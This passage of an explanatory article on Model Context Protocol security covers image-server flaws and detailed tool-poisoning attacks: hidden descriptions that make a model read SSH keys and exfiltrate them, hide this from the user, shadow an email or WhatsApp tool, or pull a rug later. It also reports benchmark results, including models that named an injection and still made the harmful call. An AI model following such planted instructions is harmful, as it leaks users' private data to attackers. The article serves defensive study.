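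Kale stresses that a handle is also part of the conversation, where prompt injection can reach it. Hidden text might cause the calling model to reveal a handle or to use one that an attacker has planted. The article's title calls the result a stolen credential, which is accurate only if the server doesn't check who owns the handle, or can't because it has no logins.

The revision replaces session IDs, a mechanism every server could share, with many mechanisms that developers design themselves, and some will design them badly. Stolen session IDs were already dangerous, so this kind of theft isn't wholly new. The revision's improvements also help only where operators adopt it. In April 2026, Censys found that 89.4% of the services it observed used the March 2025 version of the protocol, although the project had published two newer versions.

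### Image tools that accept paths and web addresses

An image server often needs an existing picture, so the calling model supplies a file path or web address. If the server opens any path or address it receives, it can also read private files or reach private networks.

When the input is a web address, the attack is called server-side request forgery. The attacker supplies an address that they can't reach themselves, and the server fetches it from inside a company's network. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54549* (2026) describes a case in meta-ads-mcp, a server for managing advertisements, whose image-upload tool fetched any address without checking it. When the server ran over the network, a stranger could use the tool without logging in. The reachable addresses included one that cloud providers reserve for giving a machine its temporary credentials. Wiz confirmed that a small share of exposed MCP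 servers hand out credentials this way.

Other image servers have had similar flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-74842* reports one in PromptShopMCP, whose developer hadn't responded or published a fix, though there was no sign that attackers had used it. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19984* reports another in mcp-florence2, a server for a model that analyses pictures. The server's developer recommended that users send its traffic through a protective proxy.

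The server blender-mcp, which connects language models to the 3D program Blender, had both dangers in one input. NVD's *CVE-2026-10661* places the flaw in the field for a reference image's address. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-10661*, an automated analysis, a tool for generating 3D models passed this field unchecked to one function that opens local files and another that fetches web pages. A patch is available.

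File paths cause trouble when a server doesn't confine them to one folder. Programmers call this path traversal, because the path leads out of the intended folder. In 2026 researchers reported it in three small media servers:

- In mcp-game-asset-gen, the weak input belonged to a tool that turns pictures into 3D models (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7594* (2026)).
- In image-gen-mcp, it was the output location of a tool for enlarging pictures (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19365* (2026)).
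- In claude-comfyui-mcp, it was the location of a picture to upload (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19371* (2026)).

None of the three projects had responded when Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published its records. INCIBE lists a more direct flaw in mcp-ffmpeg-helper, a video-processing server whose field for choosing a file format could carry a command for the operating system to run (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78430* (2026)).

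INCIBE rates the last two path flaws and the video flaw as low severity, partly because an attack has to start on the user's own machine. That rating may be too low for MCP, because the calling model writes the tool's inputs and may do so after reading text from a stranger. An attacker who can influence the model may not need any other access to the machine.

But a long list of reported flaws can exaggerate the danger. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server code repositories and concluded that only 4.1% of the flaws it identified were exploitable. Several of the servers above are also small projects, possibly with few users. Still, developers of media servers keep making the same mistake of treating an input as safe because a language model wrote it.

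### The provider and its storage

Even a server with no flaws may have to send the user's material to another company. For the kettle poster, the image server forwards the prompt and perhaps a photograph of a product that hasn't been made public. The generator needs both in readable form, so encrypting the connection doesn't hide them from the provider.

The kettle company may have agreed terms with the image server's operator, but it may not know that another provider is involved. It can't verify that either company deletes the photograph or keeps it out of training data, so it has to rely on their contracts and reputations. The provider receives a valid account key from the server's operator and may not know who the kettle company is.

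A server can also send data somewhere the user didn't expect. According to *GHSA-8G7G-HMWM-6RV2* (2026), versions of n8n-mcp before 2.50.1 included secret account keys in their telemetry, the usage data that software reports about itself. That server works with the automation program n8n, not images, but an image server that included prompts in its telemetry would leak any details of unreleased products they contained.

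Servers also need to check the data that providers send back. In addition to its reference-picture flaw, blender-mcp didn't check the file names it received when downloading textures and models from Poly Haven, an online library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66004* (2026) explains that someone who tampered with a reply from the library could make the server overwrite files elsewhere on the user's machine and eventually run code there. An attacker could alter the reply in transit, without Poly Haven's involvement.

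The finished poster may then sit in cloud storage, where anyone with the link may be able to download it. The link passes through the image server and the host, and often through the calling model's context. Any of these could expose it in a log, or the model could copy it into another tool's input. A link that expires after an hour limits the damage, but the provider may still have the file.

### The permission to call is also permission to spend

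Commercial generators cost money to use, so a user who lets a model call one also lets it spend money. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing limits on resource use among its threat categories. Missing limits are a risk with video, for example, because each call can cost far more than a line of text and the calling model may have no way to check the result.

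Suppose the model requests the six-second clip of the kettle, and the server answers that the quality was too low and the model should try again. The model can't view the clip, so it does. The fault may be real, or the operator may simply earn money from every attempt. If nothing stops the loop, the hourly cost is:

clips started per hour × seconds per clip × price per second

At an assumed price of 10 cents per second, each six-second clip costs 60 cents. If the model has to wait three minutes for every clip, it can order 20 an hour, for $12. Tasks can remove that wait, because the server accepts each job at once and a host might let the model carry on while the job runs. A model that started a new clip every ten seconds would order 360 an hour, for $216. Over a 60-hour weekend, the bill would be $720 if the model waited for each clip and $12,960 if it started one every ten seconds.

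Asking the model to be careful is a weak safeguard, since the server's text may be causing it to keep making calls. A call limit enforced by the host, or a prepaid balance with the provider, works regardless of what the model has read.

The operator can also lose money. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker can start an expensive task with one small request and disconnect, leaving the server to finish the work. The operator of an image server without logins would pay for that work. The NSA says deliberate overload can be hard to tell from heavy but legitimate use.

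### How an image server completes the lethal trifecta

Most of the failures above involve a flaw in some program, but a conversation can also become dangerous when every program works as intended. In June 2025 Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant that has all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

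Suppose the kettle company starts with only the file server, connected to a folder that nobody outside the company can write to. The assistant can read private data, but it reads nothing from strangers and has no tool for sending anything out. Someone then adds an image server to make a poster. The new server looks harmless because it can't open files or send email.

That one server supplies both missing parts. Its tool description and results are untrusted content, and the prompts sent to it can carry data out. A hostile operator could return a picture and, in an attached note, ask the model to include the launch prices in its next prompt "for consistency". If the model complied, the prices would arrive in the operator's logs as part of a normal image request.

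With the email server also connected, the trifecta is complete even without the image server. Strangers can write to the inbox, and the assistant can read the mail, open the private folder and send a reply. The image server adds another route for untrusted content to enter and for private data to leave.

Such combinations become more likely as users add servers. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports a study that estimated the chance of an exploitable setup at 36% with two servers, 52% with three, 71% with five and about 92% with ten. If each server independently had a one-in-five chance of creating a problem, the figures would be similar, at 36%, 49%, 67% and 89%. The risk should therefore be lower than estimated for users who pick reputable servers, and may be higher for those who install whatever looks useful.

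The same article gives an example in which three tools each did their ordinary job. The first fetched a web page that an attacker had written, the second converted the page and interpreted part of it as commands, and the third ran those commands.

An attack can fail even when all three parts are present, because the calling model may ignore the instruction or the user may refuse the call. But removing one part is more dependable than relying on either of those. The marketing employee could make the poster in a separate conversation, with the image server connected, the file and email servers switched off, and only an approved photograph attached. The image server could still return hostile text, but the calling model couldn't read the price list.

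## How can a tool's description take over the model that reads it?

On 1 April 2025 Invariant Labs, an AI agent security company, showed how a dishonest server operator could misuse a tool description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the attack "tool poisoning" and used a tool that adds two numbers as the main example.

### The addition tool

The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The schema had three inputs: the two numbers, and a piece of text called `sidenote`. The attack had five steps:

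1. Cursor fetched the tool's definition and copied all of it into the model's context. The description opened with a plain statement that the tool adds two numbers. Below that came an instruction to read two private files and pass their contents as `sidenote`, with a warning that the tool wouldn't work otherwise. Cursor's interface didn't show this part.
2. The user asked for a sum.
3. The model opened both files. One held Cursor's MCP settings, where users often keep login details for their other servers. The other was a private SSH key, which lets its owner log in to other computers without a password.
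4. The model requested the addition tool, with the numbers in two of the inputs and the files in the third. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the key.
5. The user approved. The server received the files and sent back the correct sum.

In case the user was suspicious, the researchers also used the description to ask the model to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not to mention the files, because mentioning them might upset the user.

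The call looked normal. The user had asked for addition, the model had picked the addition tool, the inputs fitted the schema and the answer was right. The model wrote a request, and Cursor passed it on. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the disclosure, points out in a separate account that nobody injected or ran any code.

This trick is easier to hide in an image server than in a calculator. Suppose the description of `generate_image` includes advice about lettering, followed by an instruction to find pricing files and add their contents to the prompt so that the poster matches the campaign. The marketing employee asks for a poster of the Fern kettle. The model reads the price list through the file server and writes an unusually long prompt, and the employee approves the call because it is to the tool they expected. The server's code can remove the prices before it forwards the prompt to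 the generator, so the poster looks normal.

A careful reader of a calculator's schema might question a free-text input, but an image tool needs one for its prompt, so the attacker can leak data through the prompt without adding another input. The employee could still catch the leak by reading the whole prompt before approving it, if the host shows all of it.

### Harm without a call

In the addition example, the model had to call the poisoned tool to deliver the files. Other attacks work even if the model never calls the tool. The security company Trail of Bits calls these attacks "line jumping" because the attacker's text reaches the model before the checks that are supposed to stop it.

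Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes a tool that supposedly reported on the user's computer. According to the tool's description, the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command had to begin with a certain prefix. The prefix was really a command that let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The description also listed ordinary questions for which the model should apply the rule without calling the tool. Claude Desktop and the other hosts that Trail of Bits tested followed the rule when they used other tools.

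MCP relies heavily on the host asking the user for approval before a tool runs. If the poisoned tool never runs, the host never asks about it. The host may ask about a call to another tool, but the user already trusts that tool, and many code editors let users turn off these approval requests.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until particular text appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that had no effect until the user typed a common phrase such as "thank you", at which point the model sent the attacker the conversation so far. The trigger could also be an account key or the name of an internal project. If the kettle company tested its image server by ordering a picture of a cat, the test would not reveal a description triggered by the word "Fern".

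### Which parts of a definition can carry the attack

The description is the obvious place to hide instructions because it accepts any text of any length, but the model also uses other text from the server. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), the model uses the description when it plans, the explanations of individual inputs when it fills in a request, and the tool result when it decides what to do next.

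Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tested less obvious parts of the schema in Cursor:

| Where the instruction was | What happened |
|---|---|
| The name of an input | The attack worked, although the description was clean |
| An extra field that the schema doesn't define | The attack worked |
| The list of required inputs | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected the call |
| The type of an input, such as "text" or "number" | The attack failed because Cursor rejected the schema |

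In the first test, the input's name described the contents of the user's private key, and the model filled in the input. Cursor stopped two of the attacks with its own format checks, which another host might not make. Kosman tried each variation in one host, so the tests show which fields can work but not how reliably they work.

An attacker can also use a tool's annotations to mislead the host's code rather than the model. Annotations are optional labels that a server can use to mark a tool as, for example, read-only or closed to the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but acknowledges that in practice most clients trust a server once it is installed. A host might then skip the confirmation for a tool marked read-only. The image server's operator could put that label on a tool that sends every prompt to a stranger.

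### Rug pulls

Users who would never install a tool with such a description can still end up with one through a rug pull, an attack Beurer-Kellner describes. An operator publishes something useful, waits until people depend on it, and then changes the description. The host fetches the new text the next time it requests the tool list, which might be five minutes later for the image server in the kettle example. According to Invariant Labs, some hosts in 2025 showed users a tool's description at installation but didn't notify them when it changed.

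A local server can also change because the command that starts it can include an option to download the newest version every time, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *When MCP Servers Attack*. A user who read the code carefully in March may be running different code in April.

Beurer-Kellner also warned on the programmers' forum Hacker News that a server could change its tools for one chosen user. Since July 2026, tool lists no longer vary between connections, according to Model Context Protocol. That helps with honest servers, but a dishonest operator can ignore the rule and still recognise a customer by their login. The customer sees only their own copy of the list, so they have nothing to compare it with.

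The operator can also change what the tool does without changing its definition. Kosman describes a calculator that answers a request with a fake error, asking for the user's private key before it can continue. The model fetches the key through another server and tries again, and the calculator returns the correct sum. In a second version, the MCP server itself is not malicious, and the false error comes from the weather service behind it. An image server that is not malicious could pass on a false error from its generator's provider in the same way. Storing a fingerprint of the approved definition wouldn't reveal either change.

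### Shadowing and the WhatsApp demonstration

In tool shadowing, a tool description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs first showed this by connecting Cursor to a legitimate email server and a malicious calculator. The calculator's description included a false technical reason for sending all email to one address. Cursor's assistant then sent the user's email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The wrong address appeared in the conversation only in the inputs of the email call.

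A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull. The assistant was connected to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a malicious one that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server's description was harmless when the user installed it. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with false instructions to send WhatsApp messages through a "proxy" number, which belonged to the attacker, and to include the user's recent chats, supposedly as proof of identity.

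When the user next sent a message, the model addressed it to the attacker and added whatever chat history it had already loaded. Cursor asked for approval, but its dialog showed a phone number with no name, which few people would check against their contacts, and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right.

The model never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and it sent the chats through WhatsApp itself. Encryption didn't help, because it protects a message only on the way to its recipient, and the recipient was the attacker. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped either, because the server only supplied a description.

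Switching off the malicious server's tools while leaving its text in the context also fails, because the harmful call goes to the trusted server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this in a simplified formal model. The paper also considers a stricter rule that, as soon as the model reads an untrusted description, disables every tool except the one for mailing the intended recipient. Each sending tool in the paper's model has a fixed recipient, but real email tools usually let the calling model fill in the address, so an attacker could still use the remaining tool to have mail sent elsewhere.

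Invariant Labs later carried out a similar attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message with hidden instructions. This was slightly harder because the message had to imitate the format of a tool result, and the researchers suspected that models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

### Implicit poisoning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, study a poisoned tool that makes the model replace one trusted tool with another, more powerful one. In their example, a user asks to read a file, but a description from the attacker's server leads the model to call the file server's writing tool instead and alter the user's private SSH key. The model never calls the attacker's own tool, so a monitor that watches for calls to suspicious tools does not detect the attack. In the email example, the model did the kind of thing the user had asked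 for but with the wrong address, whereas here it does something different from what the user asked. If someone at the kettle company asked to look at the price list, the model could overwrite it.

The researchers automated the writing of these descriptions, which have two parts. The first copies or paraphrases the description of the tool the user is likely to need, so that the poisoned tool seems relevant. The second contains the instruction, which three language models refine. One writes five versions, another judges whether each looks malicious, and a third acts as the target model on a set of sample requests.

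A version gets one point for each request on which the victim calls the powerful tool and half a point for each on which it calls the poisoned tool instead. If the judge objects, the version loses points equal to half the number of requests. With ten sample requests, a version that works every time but draws an objection scores five, the same as one that works half the time without an objection. The best version goes into the next round, and there are three rounds by default. The attacker doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's model or advance knowledge of what the user will ask.

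Li and colleagues also report that older injection texts, written for tool results, are much less effective in a tool description. Invariant Labs found the opposite with its WhatsApp text, which stopped working when the researchers moved it from a description to a message. Both findings make sense if an injection has to suit the place where the model reads it.

### Advertising to the model

A description can be dishonest even if it contains no request for private files. Suppose the kettle company has connected three image servers, each of which charges per picture. Each operator earns money when the model picks its tool, so it has a reason to write a flattering description.

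Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that web pages and plug-in descriptions written for language models could make a model recommend an unknown product alongside reputable brands. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to MCP in *MPMA*. They gave a model six servers that did the same job and added a sentence to one server's description calling it the best tool in the world. In most of their tests, the model picked that server every time, compared with the one time in six expected by chance.

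Because a boast like that is easy to spot, the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite descriptions in four advertising styles, such as false expert endorsement and emotional appeal. It then varied and combined the rewrites over several rounds, keeping those that looked least suspicious. The resulting descriptions were less consistent than the plain boast, but reviewers flagged them less often.

Wang and colleagues name image generation as a market where this could be profitable, though none of their eight test services made images. They estimated that a manipulative web search server could divert about $250,000 a year from its competitors. The estimate depends on guesses, including that 1% of users pay and that each paying user makes ten searches a day. Each search costs half a cent, while the six-second clip of the kettle was assumed earlier to cost 60 cents. One diverted video would therefore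 be worth as much as 120 diverted searches, so the incentive is probably stronger for generators.

It's hard to say where advertising ends and an attack begins. A description such as "good at lettering" helps the model choose well if it's true. If it's false, users can pay more for a worse picture, and their prompts also go to the company that made the claim. Competition might limit the effect. When Wang and colleagues manipulated the descriptions of six of eight competing servers, three of the five models chose one of the two servers with plain descriptions. But the other two models still chose manipulated ones, and the experiment covered only servers that tell the time.

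### How researchers classify these attacks

Several groups have tried to catalogue attacks on MCP, each in a different way. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into 12 categories by the part of the server that carries them. They separate poisoned tool definitions by purpose: getting the tool chosen, collecting more information than the job needs, redirecting the model's next steps, and impersonating another tool. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 attacks in four classes and distinguishes those that need only one malicious tool from those that work through several tools. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts 38 threats into five groups by the kind of remedy each would need.

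Researchers classify the rug pull differently. Zhao and colleagues treat it as an abuse of configuration, because the start command can fetch updates. Guo and colleagues count it as a single-tool attack, and Shen and colleagues put it under identity and supply chain, where the remedies include digital signatures. Terms also vary, and some authors use "shadowing" for a tool that copies a trusted tool's name, which Zhao and colleagues call impersonation.

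Shen and colleagues' grouping is the most useful for someone defending a host because it links each threat to a possible defence. They included a threat only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. For poisoned descriptions, the evidence includes community reports from two public server directories, Smithery and Glama, but the best-documented cases are researchers' demonstrations.

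### Is this only the old problem of untrusted software?

Some programmers thought the disclosure described nothing new. In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a Hacker News discussion in which Beurer-Kellner took part, one commenter objected that an MCP server already runs with the user's permissions, so it can read SSH keys itself without tricking a model into reading them. On this view, a poisoned tool is just another malicious package or editor plug-in.

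For local servers, the objection is largely right, and it matches Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. Users of traditional software also have to trust a publisher they can't check, and an update can make a good product harmful. Invariant Labs itself compares rug pulls to harmful updates in Python's public package index. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls have no counterpart in traditional software.

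The objection fails for remote servers, as others in the discussion pointed out. A remote server can't read the user's disk, so it has to trick the calling model into doing so (a "confused deputy" attack). In one commenter's example, a user who gives an assistant access to a key and then adds a weather tool has also given the weather company a way to get the key, probably without realising it.

Even with local servers, the usual defences against untrusted programs miss this attack. A sandbox can keep the program away from private files, but it has to let the description through so that the model can use the tool. A scanner that looks for malicious code will find only a function that correctly adds two numbers. Afterwards, the log may show only that a trusted email tool sent a message from the user's account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)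 explains that the malicious component needs no access to files or email, because it can cause the shared model to use tools that have it. The paper concludes that isolating each server isn't enough and that limits have to apply to each flow of data.

Attacking with text is less reliable than attacking with code, because a malicious program can read the price list whenever it has permission, while a poisoned description works only if the calling model follows its instructions.

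## How often does tool poisoning work, and does anything but the model stop it?

In tests run in July 2026, the most resistant model followed the poisoned tool description in 0.4% of attacks, and the least resistant did so in 49.7%. Most of the software around the models did little to stop the attacks, and when it did help, it was usually by accident.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made an early large measurement of tool poisoning in *MCPTox*. They took 353 real tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases. Each case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool whose description called for something harmful. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful step with one of the server's legitimate tools.

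The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Models almost never detected the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the hidden instruction.

Attacks that changed one input of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that used a background rule to trigger a different call succeeded 26.7% of the time. The kettle company's risk is closer to the first kind, because adding a launch price to an image prompt is also a small change to a call the user wanted.

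Wang and colleagues scored the tool calls that models requested, not what happened when a tool ran, so their figures don't show how often data would have reached an attacker. They also reported that more capable models were often easier to exploit, but newer results have cast doubt on this.

### A test that recorded whether the data arrived

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026), Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace actually ran the attacks to find out whether frameworks help stop them. A framework is a code library that developers use to build an assistant around a model. It fetches the tool definitions, puts them in the model's context and runs the calls. The study covered 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups, which were 11 frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface with no framework.

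For each combination, the researchers connected the assistant to a legitimate server, which had five tools for handling files and exchanging data over the web, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned tools. They planted a secret in a shared folder and used a separate test server to log every request that reached the attacker's address. They then gave the model a harmless task.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if it produced a tool call that served the attacker, for example by including the attacker's address, or if the test server received a request. By that standard, 2,113 of the 9,215 scored cases (22.9%) succeeded. The other combinations weren't scored because they ended in errors or couldn't run. A second full run changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

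The evidence behind those successes varies in strength:

| Strongest evidence | Cases | Share of successes | Share of all scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful tool call went out, but nothing reached the test server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the test server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the test server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The 12.1% is the share of successful attacks that stole the secret. Of all 9,215 cases, 255 involved verified theft, about 2.8%.

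That figure is a minimum. In 1,067 of the cases with the weakest evidence, the model called a tool on the malicious server, but the test version of that tool only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, which may have included the secret. In another 290 cases, the model read a planted file but sent nothing.

Success depended heavily on how the instruction was written. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66.0% of the time, while a Unicode-encoded instruction failed in all 209 of its scored cases.

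### Most of the resistance came from the model

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
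| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

The best models now detect many of these attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 cases and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with no sign of detecting the attack.

A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten cases, but in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. A host that paused whenever the model raised such a warning might have stopped those four calls.

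A low rate can also mean that a model is bad at using tools. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. They didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so R1's rate may be low partly because it failed to make the calls an attack needed. This explanation is less likely for Opus 4.8, because its refusals were recorded.

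### The framework barely mattered, with two accidental exceptions

Eight of the 11 frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The baseline rate was 25.3%, so using one of these eight gave no more protection on average than using no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli count the baseline as a ninth framework and found no statistically significant difference among the nine. They also read the code and found that none of the frameworks checks a tool's description before passing it to the model.

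The other three frameworks differed for technical reasons:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server had copied a legitimate tool's name, so those attacks failed before the model saw them.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the call that would have sent data out, and nothing reached the test server. The model still requested the harmful call, so another way of running tools could have let it through.
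- smolagents (34.4%) shows tools to the model as pieces of Python code. The researchers think this bypasses safety training that used the more common format.

The nine frameworks' results are nearly equal partly because of how they were tested. For five of them, including smolagents, the researchers' own code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious definition when two tools had the same name. They did this because those frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the definitions. In ordinary use, some of the five might have blocked the same attacks as Pydantic AI.

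The averages also don't show how much results for individual models varied. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks, and the median spread was 10.2 points. A developer who has already chosen a model may therefore still benefit from testing it with several frameworks.

The provider's content filter, another barrier outside the model, refused the request in 68 cases with Claude Fable 5 before the model had produced any output. The researchers counted these cases as errors and left them out of the success rate.

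### Scanners, filters and warning labels

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner, the kind of check that the frameworks lack. When a server registers its tools, the scanner checks each description for encoded text, phrases that resemble instructions, and a length of more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

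The search for instruction-like phrases accounted for every detection, and the other two checks added only false alarms. The 25 missed scenarios either put the instruction outside the description or worded it differently, for example as a company policy or in another language.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, such as a recommendation to use a newer version. A legitimate image server's descriptions might also name another tool, for example by telling the model to use `edit_image` for corrections. At this false-alarm rate, a user with 40 harmless tools would see about three warnings, and people tend to stop reading warnings when many are false.

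A filter based on a language model did no better in another study. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 attacks against eight models in a sealed test environment and checked its files and logs for damage. They then added filters based on LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for unsafe content. The attacks' success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% against GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

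The researchers suggest that the filter interfered with Gemini's own caution, but the rise is about three runs out of 160 and could be due to chance. Their explanation for the filter's weakness is more convincing. A poisoned description presents the harmful step as a technical requirement, so the filter treats it as an explanation of how the tool works.

*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) instead tested a warning that told the model to inspect a tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code was unavailable. The share of cases in which the model at least partly complied with the attack fell from 90.6% to 9.4%. But when the attacker had also planted a false memory that the user approved of the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. Adding a note that past records were unverified lowered it to 4.4%.

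A few sentences of text had large effects, but the effects still depend on the model, and Han found that models varied in how they resolved the conflict between warning and memory. The rule is also impractical for remote generators. The kettle company can't read the code on an outside company's image server, so a model that obeyed the warning would never make the poster.

### Seven finished applications

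A host built on a framework can add approval windows and other protections. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts, which they call clients, in November 2025. They tried four attacks on each: reading private files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a disguised link, and downloading and running a script.

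Of the 28 combinations, the researchers rated 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Four of the unsafe ratings went to Cursor, which failed every test. The fifth went to Cline, an assistant for code editors, which ran the script when explicitly instructed to, as long as the web address didn't look suspicious. Five of the seven hosts didn't check descriptions at all before using them, and the other two checked them only partly.

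Many of the safe results came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue (another assistant for code editors) blocked the file-reading attack because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out. Other protections were again accidental. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the disguised-link test because they run in a text terminal, where the study found that such links couldn't be created.

Huang and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the clients didn't all use the same model. Cursor used its default model selection, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. The study also gives one verdict for each combination, not a success rate. It does show that clients differ in what they let users see. Cline displayed a call's inputs clearly, while Cursor and Langflow hid much of them.

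### Five reports and five rejections

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five separate disclosures. All five were unsuccessful:

- The maintainers of MCP's software development kit rejected a report about rug pulls. They said the protection is for the host to review tool calls, and that a notice controlled by the attacker wouldn't help.
- LangChain said its library should pass on what the server supplies exactly as it is, and that this is the wrong place for validation.
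- LangChain also rejected a second report, which said its code silently skips the check of a tool's inputs against the schema. It replied that the code works as intended.
- Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes those servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes Haystack, called the behaviour part of a trusted configuration and said users should vet outside servers as they would any other service. It did agree to make its documentation clearer.

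The vendors' position on descriptions is reasonable, because a general-purpose library can't know which instructions a user would want, and the researchers' own scanner missed more than half of the attacks. LangChain's second reply is harder to defend, because checking inputs against a schema doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. Refusing duplicate tool names is similarly simple, and it stopped 14 scenarios in Pydantic AI.

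The replies leave a gap in protection. The library's makers rely on the host or the user to stop attacks, and many hosts rely on the model. But the user may see only a shortened version of the call, and no model provider guarantees resistance to injection, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. A model update could also change that resistance without any change to the surrounding software.

### Are more capable models easier to fool?

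Several studies of older models concluded that they are. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes that can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes tested. Size had a much less regular effect. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter model than against the 8-billion one (27.1% against 41.8%), and less often against the largest model than against the second largest.

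*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) describes an "inverse scaling law", in which security falls as capability rises. Its results for poisoned tool descriptions fit this pattern. GPT-4o-mini followed a harmful instruction added to a description in 2.6% of cases and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 4.9%, but GPT-5 did so in 48.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 66.9%. Across all the attacks tested, however, GPT-5's rate of 37.2% was below the average of 40.4%, largely because it almost never obeyed fake errors or user messages in tool results.

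Liu and colleagues call the pattern a "paradox of capability". They suggest that a harmful request may need several steps, and that a weaker model may be safe only because it can't complete them.

Newer results contradict the general rule. In the cross-framework study, Anthropic's three newest models all had rates below 2%, while its two older ones were above 12%. But Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Large 2. If capability alone determined vulnerability, both developers' newer models should have moved in the same direction. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developer's safety training is the most likely explanation.

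*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied attacks on WebMCP, a related technology that lets web pages offer tools to an assistant. It found that newer models resisted several kinds of misleading description better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. In one case, the attacks' average success rate fell from 35% to 17%. But attacks that depended on a tool's presence rather than its wording still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

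A public competition provides a broader comparison, although its attackers mostly hid their text in tool results, files and web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher scores on a hard science test were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

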